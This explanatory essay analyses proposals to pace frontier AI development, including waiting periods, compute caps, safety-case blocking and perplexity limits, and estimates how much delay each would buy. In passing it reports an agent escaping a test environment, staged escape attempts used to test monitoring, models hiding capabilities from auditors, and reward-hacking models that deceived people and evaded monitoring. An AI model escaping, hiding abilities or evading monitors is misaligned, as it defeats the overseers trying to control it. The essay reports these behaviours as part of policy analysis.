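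Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough if companies try hard to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. That might be acceptable for a rule about how a company divides its computing power, but a waiting period is easier to evade. A company could ask Model B which of a hundred planned experiments were worth running, then have Model A run them. Asking would take very little computing power, so an auditor who had accounted for 94% of the company's computing could still miss the most valuable use of the new model.

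No auditor will catch every such conversation, but large violations should be much easier to see. Full RSI would need many agents working for long periods, and they would leave records across the company's systems. Dean and Larsen also want misreporting to carry real liability, for example by including the reports in a company's financial disclosures. They expect a chief executive who had to vouch for the figures would want them checked carefully. They acknowledge that executives could still lie, or that employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge.

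### Who bears the cost

Amodei writes, as Lotz reports, that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a wait of two or three months matters a lot to the leader. How much it matters depends on what the law means by "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose a rival finishes a model exactly as capable as Model B on April 15. If the law compares new models with the best in the industry, the rival's model doesn't count as a significant advance. Its researchers can use it immediately, 45 days before the leader's researchers can use Model B, which would give companies a reason to come second. If the law compares each new model with the same company's earlier ones, the rival has to wait until July 14 and the leader keeps its advantage.

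Comparing each company with itself therefore seems fairer, and the leader would have less reason to resist the law. But a company that had fallen behind might have to wait before using a model no better than ones its competitors had been using for months, which would slow it down without making the frontier any safer. Annawang's minimum level of capability would help if regulators kept raising it as the frontier advanced.

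A newcomer would have another disadvantage during the wait because, unlike an established company, it would have no previous frontier model of its own to use. It could use a competitor's model only as far as the competitor's terms allowed, or download an open-weight model that was some months out of date. It would also have to pay for logs and audits from a smaller budget.

Most small companies would be exempt because they are nowhere near the frontier. Those that build products on other companies' models might benefit, because a developer that can't yet use its new model for capabilities research has more reason to use its chips to serve customers. Patel's amendment would also require the developer to release the model before using it for that research.

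## How much delay the waiting period would buy

A 60-day wait would add fewer than 60 days to each generation of models, because researchers can keep using the previous model. The added delay depends on how much the new model helps with research, and it changes once new models arrive less than 60 days apart.

### A simple illustration

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the company from the earlier example has just finished Model B and wants to build Model C. Its researchers would need 240 days with Model A's help, but only 120 with Model B's, because Model B would double their speed. If they have to wait 60 days before using Model B, they can do a quarter of the work with Model A in that time. They then switch to Model B and finish the rest in 90 days. Model C arrives after 150 days instead of 120, so the 60-day wait delays Model C by 30 days.

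More generally, let W be the work a generation needs, s the speed of research with the old model, and S the speed with the new one. Without a wait, the generation takes W/S days. With a wait of L days, researchers get through sL of the work before the wait ends, and do the remaining W − sL at speed S. The total time is

L + (W − sL)/S = W/S + L(1 − s/S)

so the wait adds L(1 − s/S) days. The amount of work has dropped out of this result, which means that a difficult generation loses no more days than an easy one. What matters is the ratio of the two speeds. If the new model made research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait would cost five or six days. If it made research ten times as fast, the wait would cost 54.

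The formula holds as long as L does not exceed W/s, the time the generation would take with the old model alone. If L is longer, the researchers finish Model C before they are allowed to use Model B.

Each new model probably makes research less than twice as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times, based on METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. One version of their forecast uses 1.2 for May. If both figures are right, researchers limited to May's models in November would work at about 70% of full speed, and a 60-day wait would set them back about 18 days. Successive models are usually less than six months apart, so each wait would cause a shorter delay, but there would be more waits.

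Computing power also limits how much a better model can speed up research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers can't find out which ideas work without chips to test them. He uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of both people and AI. If Model B doubled the labour but the company had no more chips, research would speed up by only 46%. A 60-day wait would then delay research by 19 days instead of 30.

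METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more chips, which also speed up research. If he is right, withholding the newest model slows a company less than METR's figures suggest. He concludes that limits on research computing look better by comparison.

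### When models arrive before the wait is over

The table extends the invented example by a few more generations, on the assumption that each takes the same amount of work, each new model again doubles the speed of research, and the company starts on the next model as soon as it finishes the last. It shows the day on which the company finishes each model, counting from the end of Model B's training.

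| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 120 | 127 | 150 |
| D | 180 | 194 | 240 |
| E | 210 | 231 | 300 |
| F | 225 | 253 | 330 |
| G | 232.5 | 267.5 | 360 |

A 14-day wait adds seven days to each generation. A 60-day wait adds 30 days to each of the first three, as the formula predicts, but only 15 to Model F. The company finishes Model E on day 300 and can't use it for research until day 360. By then, the researchers have already built Model F in 30 days with the help of Model D. With Model E, they would have needed only 15. A wait can't delay a generation by more than the time the newest model would have saved, and that saving shrinks as the generations get shorter.

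The loss rises again, to 22.5 days for Model G. The researchers are still using Model D, but without the law they would have had Model F, which is two generations newer and makes research four times as fast. Soon afterwards they are three generations behind. The faster the company could otherwise go, the further behind the newest model the wait leaves its researchers.

This is why the wait resembles Amodei's control rod. Without the wait, the generations in the example take 120 days, then 60, 30, 15 and so on, so the company would build infinitely many models before day 240. A 60-day wait would slow even this company, though no real company could move that fast, since experiments take time and each advance tends to be harder than the last.

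### How the AI Futures model works

A serious forecast needs a more realistic account of how AI speeds up research. Both detailed estimates for Amodei's waiting period rely on the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A takeoff, also called an intelligence explosion, is the period in which AI progress accelerates because AI does more and more of the research.

The model simulates the feedback loop that the waiting period is supposed to slow. As AI systems improve, they take over more research tasks and get better at choosing experiments, an ability the forecasters call research taste. In the model, computing power grows on a fixed schedule regardless of how fast AI progresses. ronbodkin, who has built a variant of the model, considers this assumption reasonable over about two years unless the market crashes (*AI Takeoff*, 2026).

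According to ronbodkin, AI's research taste in the AI Futures model improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. A person three standard deviations above the median researcher would have better taste than about 99.9% of researchers. In the typical run that fits METR's findings, AI had already reached the median researcher's level by September 2026. Improving by another three standard deviations would take a year at the 2025 pace, or about seven months at 1.7 times that pace, and less if progress kept accelerating.

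Nobody knows the right values for such quantities, so the team gives each a range, runs the simulation many times, and reports the median result. For its November forecast, it kept only the runs in which AI's contribution to the speed of progress matched the factor of 1.7 it had derived from METR's report. That figure is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

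The forecasts use two main milestones. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which fully automates AI research. A company has roughly reached it when it would rather do research with AI and no humans than with the world's best human team and no AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

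Lifland and his co-authors all think that, without a deliberate slowdown, the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of reaching the second before 2028 at 35% to 65%. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence.

### The estimates

The table gathers the published estimates for the waiting period and, for comparison, for two other ways to slow down.

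| Rule | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic can no longer stop its AI | At most 84 days | Häggström |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
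| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Dean and Larsen |

A waiting period delays later milestones more than earlier ones because the company goes through more waits before reaching them. Judging by Lifland's medians, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the time between the two main milestones by very roughly one and a half to three months. This extra time may be the most valuable part of the delay. Companies would by then have AIs that can do research as well as the best people, and could put them to work on alignment if they had reason to trust them. A badly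 aligned model could also do the most damage to its successors between those milestones.

In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days, compared with 2.1 for each day of the 60-day wait. The shorter wait also causes more delay per day in the invented example, because as the generations get shorter, a short wait stays shorter than them for longer and so keeps delaying the company by the full amount. The same reason probably explains Gould and Bostock's results. The example's totals for Model G, 35 and 127.5 days, are close to theirs only by coincidence, and other assumptions about the work or the speeds would give quite different totals.

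The pretraining delay has little effect because the company's researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks and can use the improvements when the run begins. Lifland thinks the estimated slowdown of 2 to 3 days is slightly low, but even a week would be far less than the six weeks the delay appears to offer.

Häggström calculated his figure by multiplication, not simulation. He assumes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic goes through six more generations of Claude before its AI can no longer be stopped. He also assumes that progress stops during each 14-day wait and that researchers don't save up improvements to use afterwards. The waits would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days of delay. He calls these assumptions optimistic and thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half his upper bound, which is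 plausible because research would continue during the waits.

Over six generations, the waits that Amodei recommends to lawmakers would total 360 to 540 days. Even if all research stopped during every wait, they would delay AI development by at most about a year and a half.

Dean and Larsen's cap appears to be much stronger than a waiting period. In their example of a company that isn't pacing, capabilities research takes 64% of the computing power, so a 15% cap would remove more than three quarters of the computing power for that research. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, this loss would cut the speed of research roughly in half, even if the amount of labour stayed the same. The cap would slow the company from the first day, while a waiting period would only deprive it of the new model's advantage over the one it already uses.

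But a longer wait might compete with a cap. In November, a week before Amodei's essay, elifland and romeo compared caps with deployment lags. They rated caps as similarly good or slightly better, but said they might well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, using the cap to slow research immediately and the lag for its long-term and structural benefits. They thought the two were close enough that people should push for either one if it proved significantly more feasible.

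### How far to trust the numbers

Lifland's figures and those of Gould and Bostock agree well. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, a little more than Lifland's lower figure for TED-AI. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. If the project has misjudged how much AI speeds up research, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

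The model recently made a large error. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the runs that match METR's findings corrects the starting point, but it would not fix any flaw in the model's structure.

ronbodkin's variant shows how much can depend on one assumption. It divides research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at full scale. AI can practise this, because a company can run the larger experiment and check. The other is knowing whether a measured improvement is worth anything in real use. For example, a new training method might raise a model's score on programming tests without making it more helpful to programmers. This is harder to check, so ronbodkin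 has AI improve at it by only half a standard deviation per year of progress, instead of three. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. With three standard deviations for both skills, it arrives in June 2027.

That is a difference of 20 months, several times the delay from a 60-to-90-day wait. The difference is in when the milestone would arrive without any slowdown, and its effect on the delay from waiting is less clear. If each new model sped up research less, each wait would cause less delay, but a longer takeoff would also leave time for more waits.

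Simpler methods also give different starting points. When Lifland and his co-authors extended recent trends in a straight line or an exponential curve, they got dates for SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. The simulation gave a median of February 2027 when it had to match only the November speed-up, and a later date when it also had to match the slower progress of May. Lifland stresses that his estimates of delay are medians from wide distributions, so a delay well above or below two months would not contradict them. The same caution applies to Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days, which looks more precise than any such forecast can be.

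### What the estimates assume about the rule

Lifland calls his assumptions generous. He assumes the legal waiting period is in force from January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal would exempt some smaller upgrades, and having a law in force that January is practically impossible because the new Congress only takes its seats that month.

Starting the waiting period late could remove much of its benefit. In the invented example, if the 60-day rule first applied to Model D, which the company would have finished on day 180, Model G would arrive 67.5 days late instead of 127.5. If a real law took effect in the autumn of 2027 and a company had already automated its research that summer, the law would not have delayed that milestone. It could still slow later progress, and by then each new model might speed up research a great deal.

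The figures for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in place throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has so far adopted it only as an experiment. If other companies don't join, the wait could also delay AI progress worldwide by less than it delays Anthropic's. Suppose Anthropic would have been the first to automate nearly all white-collar work, two weeks ahead of OpenAI. If the wait held Anthropic back by four weeks, OpenAI would get there first, only two weeks later than Anthropic would have.

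### Compared with "an extra year or two"

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before "critical capabilities". Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would add about four months. Lifland estimates that a 90-day wait would add at most five months, and that is for a late milestone. If "critical capabilities" means the point at which AI can do AI research without people, the relevant figure is about two months.

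Two to five months is still a substantial share of the time that may remain. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in early 2028, as Jurkovic suggests, a four-month delay would lengthen the period between December 2026 and its arrival by a little under a third. Researchers could use the extra time to study one or two more generations of models before the most dangerous ones arrived. Lifland calls the legal waiting period helpful and the 14-day version "non-negligible", and recommends a longer one.

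Amodei has a separate principle for slowing the frontier as a whole, so it would be unfair to judge his whole plan by these numbers. But the wait is the only part of his proposed law that specifies a number of days, and the estimates suggest that most of an extra year would have to come from a much longer wait or from something else.

At the rate Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, delaying AI development by one year would require a wait of nearly six months, and delaying it by two years would require almost a year. The required waits are probably longer, since longer waits seem to add less delay per day. A one-year delay may require something closer to the nine-month lag that Lifland and his colleagues proposed in August. In the invented example, a 270-day wait delays Model G by 390 days. Going from 60 days to 90 adds only about a month and a half to Lifland's estimate of the delay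 for white-collar work, so the agency's power to extend the wait matters much more than whether Congress starts with 60 or 90 days.

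## Blocking unsafe models or capping research compute

Amodei's fifth principle, "Pacing the Frontier", aims to slow the overall growth of capabilities. The waiting period restricts only one source of that growth, the help that a new model gives its developers. A company could still train a far more capable successor by buying more chips or coming up with better research ideas. Amodei considers two legal measures to address this. One is a compute cap, which would limit the computing power a company may use for AI research and development. The other would block companies from training or deploying models past certain levels of capability until their safeguards have caught up, an approach the AI Futures Project calls safety-case-based pacing. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and British regulators require one from nuclear plant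 operators.

Amodei prefers blocking unsafe models to capping research compute. Lifland quotes him describing blocking as stopping models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This preference fits Amodei's belief that the danger depends on how people build AI, because blocking delays a careless company and lets a careful one continue, while a cap slows both.

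It also requires someone to judge which companies should have to pause. Amodei suggests that Congress could give this job to the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which would determine when a pause is warranted. The Center would presumably have to apply the thresholds, hear the company's evidence and decide when work could resume. A compute cap would need a regulator too, but its job would mainly be to check a company's figures against a limit already set by law.

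### One planned model under both rules

Suppose a company has computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and uses 64% of it for capabilities research, the share in Dean and Larsen's example. The company wants to start training Model C on June 1, 2027. Training would take 40,000 chips for 60 days, so with no rule it would finish on July 31.

Now suppose the law caps capabilities research at 15%, so the company may use 15,000 chips for all such research, including training. Auditors add up its computing, convert other types of chip into H100 equivalents, and check that the company has classified its work honestly. The regulator doesn't need to know what Model C can do. If the company used its whole allowance on Model C, training would take 160 days, until November 8, and its researchers could run no other capabilities experiments in the meantime. It would more likely train a smaller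 model or look for a method that needs less computing.

Under the blocking rule, the regulator first needs to know whether Model C will cross a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and the company forecasts that Model C will cross it. The regulator then asks whether the company could stop thieves from copying the weights, and whether its monitoring would catch a swarm of agents trying to escape. Testers stage 100 escape attempts using Model B, and the monitoring catches 93. The regulator requires 99, so training can't start. Engineers fix the monitoring in three weeks, and training runs from June 22 to August 21 on all 40,000 chips. The company then has to repeat the tests with Model C before using it, since a more capable model may be better at hiding.

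| | 15% compute cap | Blocking at a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator measures | Share of computing power spent on capabilities research | Expected abilities of Model C, quality of security and monitoring |
| Decision on June 1 | Training may start, on at most 15,000 chips | Training may not start |
| End of training | November 8 | August 21 |
| What would bring that date forward | A cheaper training method, or more chips in total | A faster repair of the monitoring |

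Blocking delays this company by 21 days, and the cap delays it by 100. But if the engineers had never got the monitoring to catch more than 95 escapes in a hundred, the company could not have trained Model C at all under the blocking rule. Under the cap, it would have had Model C by November, with monitoring that still missed several escapes in a hundred.

The regulator's task would also be harder than the example suggests, because choosing the pass mark would be one of the contested judgement calls that Lifland considers unavoidable.

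### The case against safety cases

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project published a critique of this approach, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), on the same day as Amodei's essay. In the version Westover critiques, a company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying the model. If outside auditors are not convinced, development halts until the company has addressed their concerns.

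Westover's first objection is that blocking unsafe models slows development too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake well before the edge, even if he knows exactly where it is, because the brakes may work less well than he expects. Westover argues that blocking only harmful deployments would be a mistake even if a magic box could identify with certainty which ones would cause direct harm. Thieves could steal a company's methods and use them to build a dangerous model that the company had never deployed.

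Amodei's version partly addresses this objection. It would let a regulator block training as well as deployment, and because security is one of the conditions, the regulator could stop a company whose secrets were too easy to steal. But it applies only once a threshold is reached, and stolen methods can be dangerous before then.

Waiting also makes it harder to get others to slow down. Rivals and foreign governments have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous. A company that accepts the disadvantages of slowing down now is more believable and leaves more time to negotiate. Westover adds that blocking unsafe models gives companies a reason not to run them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as cybersecurity tests, which could make the models seem safer than they are.

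The more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement while under great pressure to let progress continue, and Westover expects them to give way. Companies would then go on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". This could happen even if everyone acted in good faith. METR's October reviewers found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was low. A regulator in their position would have to stop a leading company for inadequate evidence despite agreeing with its conclusion.

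Westover also worries that safety cases could delay companies for too long, letting an adversary build powerful AI first. Both worries follow from the lack of an agreed standard. Without one, a timid regulator would approve everything, a strict one might approve nothing, and a biased one could be timid with some companies and strict with others.

### The case for a cap

A cap avoids most of these judgements, and it takes effect before anyone has proved that a particular model is dangerous. Westover thinks the Hugging Face attack and the companies' security failures are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe.

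Dean and Larsen propose using the freed computing power for other work. In their example, cutting capabilities research from 64% to 19% of compute raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. The shares for research that doesn't add to capabilities and for classifiers that check for misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. The company can therefore sell far more use of its existing models while it slows down, which shareholders should find easier to accept than an idle data centre.

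They argue that any proposal that slows AI development must either reduce one of its inputs, such as chips or labour, or make companies use its inputs less efficiently. Like Lifland, they want audited records of computing power under nearly every scheme, so the need for such records doesn't favour a cap over blocking.

Dean and Larsen think the year their cap might gain is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and should be used to negotiate something more durable. Westover would accept a cap as one of several stopgaps, and suggests limiting spending on AI research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or even to zero. The other stopgaps are a six-month version of the waiting period and a ban on doing AI research with any model made after January 2026.

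### What blocking does better

Under a cap, a company that improves its monitoring gets no extra research compute. Under blocking, the company in the example couldn't use Model C until its engineers had improved the monitoring, so finishing that work sooner helped it compete. Blocking therefore gives every developer a commercial reason to work on safety, including those that care little about it. It would also give companies in Amodei's race to the top a stronger incentive than a good reputation among job applicants.

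The value of this incentive depends on the tests. The easiest way to satisfy the regulator might be to train a model to behave well on whatever the regulator measures. A company will probably have to build monitoring that works if testers vary the escape attempts and keep them secret. But if the safety case consists mostly of documents, the company may improve the documents without improving the monitoring.

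A cap gives companies an incentive to get more progress out of each chip. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter, Tenobrus, who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit that counts only chips would weaken as this continued. If the limit were a percentage, a company could also double its allowance by doubling its stock of chips. Westover's limit, fixed to spending in 2026, would prevent that but would still weaken as efficiency improved. Blocking has neither problem, because the regulator looks at what the model can do, regardless of how much computing power the company used to make it.

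Cutting capabilities research may also make little difference. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51% in one scenario, and from 25% to 14% in another. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better.

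That seems to count against a cap, which would give customers more computing power. But Gan's regulator must ensure that every capability arrives by a fixed deadline, so the model excludes the long slowdowns that the AI Futures Project most wants. The model also assumes a certain rate at which safety research reduces the danger, and the two sides' disagreement is about that rate.

Some people at Anthropic share Amodei's preference, including Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher to whom elifland and romeo were responding. He favours blocking internal deployment over moving computing power, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. Congress could also combine the two approaches by capping research computing now and letting a company exceed the cap once it had a convincing safety case. Companies would still have a reason to invest in safety, and a regulator who couldn't decide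 would leave the cap in place instead of having to choose between halting development and letting it continue at full speed.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Also on November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It treats human control as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under its two principles, the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

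Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to commit to this. They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that Altman and Brockman say the pause had "a real competitive cost."

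OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI does tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But the limit moves whenever safeguards are sufficient, and someone has to decide when they are. OpenAI's plan is therefore a form of safety-case-based pacing with an added measure for the thresholds, and Westover's doubts about who makes that decision apply to it too.

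### Perplexity in numbers

The measure is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

Suppose a model gives the next three words of a test sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. Because there are three words, the average is the cube root, 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

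Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, known as log-perplexity or pretraining loss. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

which gives 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a vast body of data. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

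He also published OpenAI's figures, although they give competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

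If the acceleration is real, it is a reason to want a limit soon, because a change that used to take seven years would now take one.

### Kaplan's reply

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain what was wrong with the measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did both on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shares the company's loss curve and offers to work with others on common measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

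The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for good results. This is where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan compares loss with a capability index that Anthropic calls the AECI, on which higher scores are better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from his article:

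| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Nearly the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | About 0.876 | 137 |

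A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built in between.

The second drawback is that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. A shared test would fix this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build one fairly easily.

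Gaming is harder to prevent, because a company would cheat by making its model look worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives every word containing the letter Z a probability of zero. A single such word in the test would make the model's perplexity infinite, so the company would stay within any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could also change how it divides text into tokens, or train the model to predict several tokens at once, and it might have good reasons to do so. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors to read the training methods and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

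Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to earn them by cheating. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites another point from the same reply, that companies could use the time under the limit to find better training methods. Progress could then jump when the limit rose.

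Approaches that don't use perplexity also have this last problem. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company under a compute cap could move its chips back to capabilities research as soon as the cap ended. Waiting periods, they add, hold back abilities that a company can later use all at once. They think the resulting jump in capabilities does net harm only if it outweighs the time gained beforehand.

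Kaplan wants several measures instead of a single limit. They would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are much closer to what Amodei fears than perplexity, a score for predicting text. But perplexity gives auditors a number to start from, while the last two are harder to measure. A model could hide its ability to evade monitoring, and even METR was unsure how much AI was contributing at Anthropic.

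### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their perplexity stays the same. He looked at open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With perplexity held fixed, scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve their pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

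Larsen and colleagues fear that the limit might not stop the most important step. They find it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into AI that can fully automate AI research. That AI could then most likely build something smarter despite the limit.

They still support it, even as a simple promise not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Companies could add limits on reinforcement learning and new pretraining methods later, once they were used to following a shared standard. But a reasonable third party would need to judge whether companies were complying, and Pachocki doesn't name one.

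## What Anthropic has done on its own

No company has to follow these limits yet, but Anthropic has begun to hold back its own models in four ways. Press reports have often failed to distinguish between them.

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
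| Release pause | The general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Internal deployment delay | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | While it continued testing and strengthened its controls |
| 14-day wait | The use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days after training |

### Pretraining, release and internal use

The six-week delay applies to pretraining, not to public release. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time.

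CyberScoop gave a different account, which combined three separate measures. It reported that Anthropic was delaying its latest model's public release and limiting employees' use of it, which would give researchers six more weeks to work on safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, correctly describes a training delay in the text, but the headline refers to a release. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) correctly refers to training in the headline too.

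Anthropic will only start pretraining the model in January, and the later stages of training and testing will follow. The mistaken reports would lead readers to expect a finished model that month. Customers may not notice the delay for months. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the current Claude models stay on sale.

The release pause affects customers sooner and has no end date. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) leads with this measure. Amodei writes that Anthropic has pushed back some launches because it found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". These classifiers detect and block attempts to use a model for harm, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Amodei refers to "general release", which seems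 to allow Anthropic to give selected customers access.

Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October partly by pointing out that the company had previously held back its Mythos model for four months. That is nearly three times as long as the pretraining delay.

The internal deployment delay also concerns a model that Anthropic had already trained. Amodei writes that the company limited the model's use "while we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls". The delay is the only one of the four measures that he describes as having already happened. Anthropic has thus shown that it can restrict its own researchers' access to a new model, which the 14-day wait will require it to do regularly.

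### What the company is doing with the time

A company has to secure its computers before a training run begins, because the weights become worth stealing before the run ends. Some alignment work also has to happen before training, since researchers choose much of the training data and many of the methods in advance. Both are reasons to delay the start of training, not just the release.

Amodei says Anthropic acted proactively and did not delay because of an incident or a credible concern about one. Nolan mentions rumours from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts think the claims are overblown, so the rumours give little reason to doubt Amodei's explanation.

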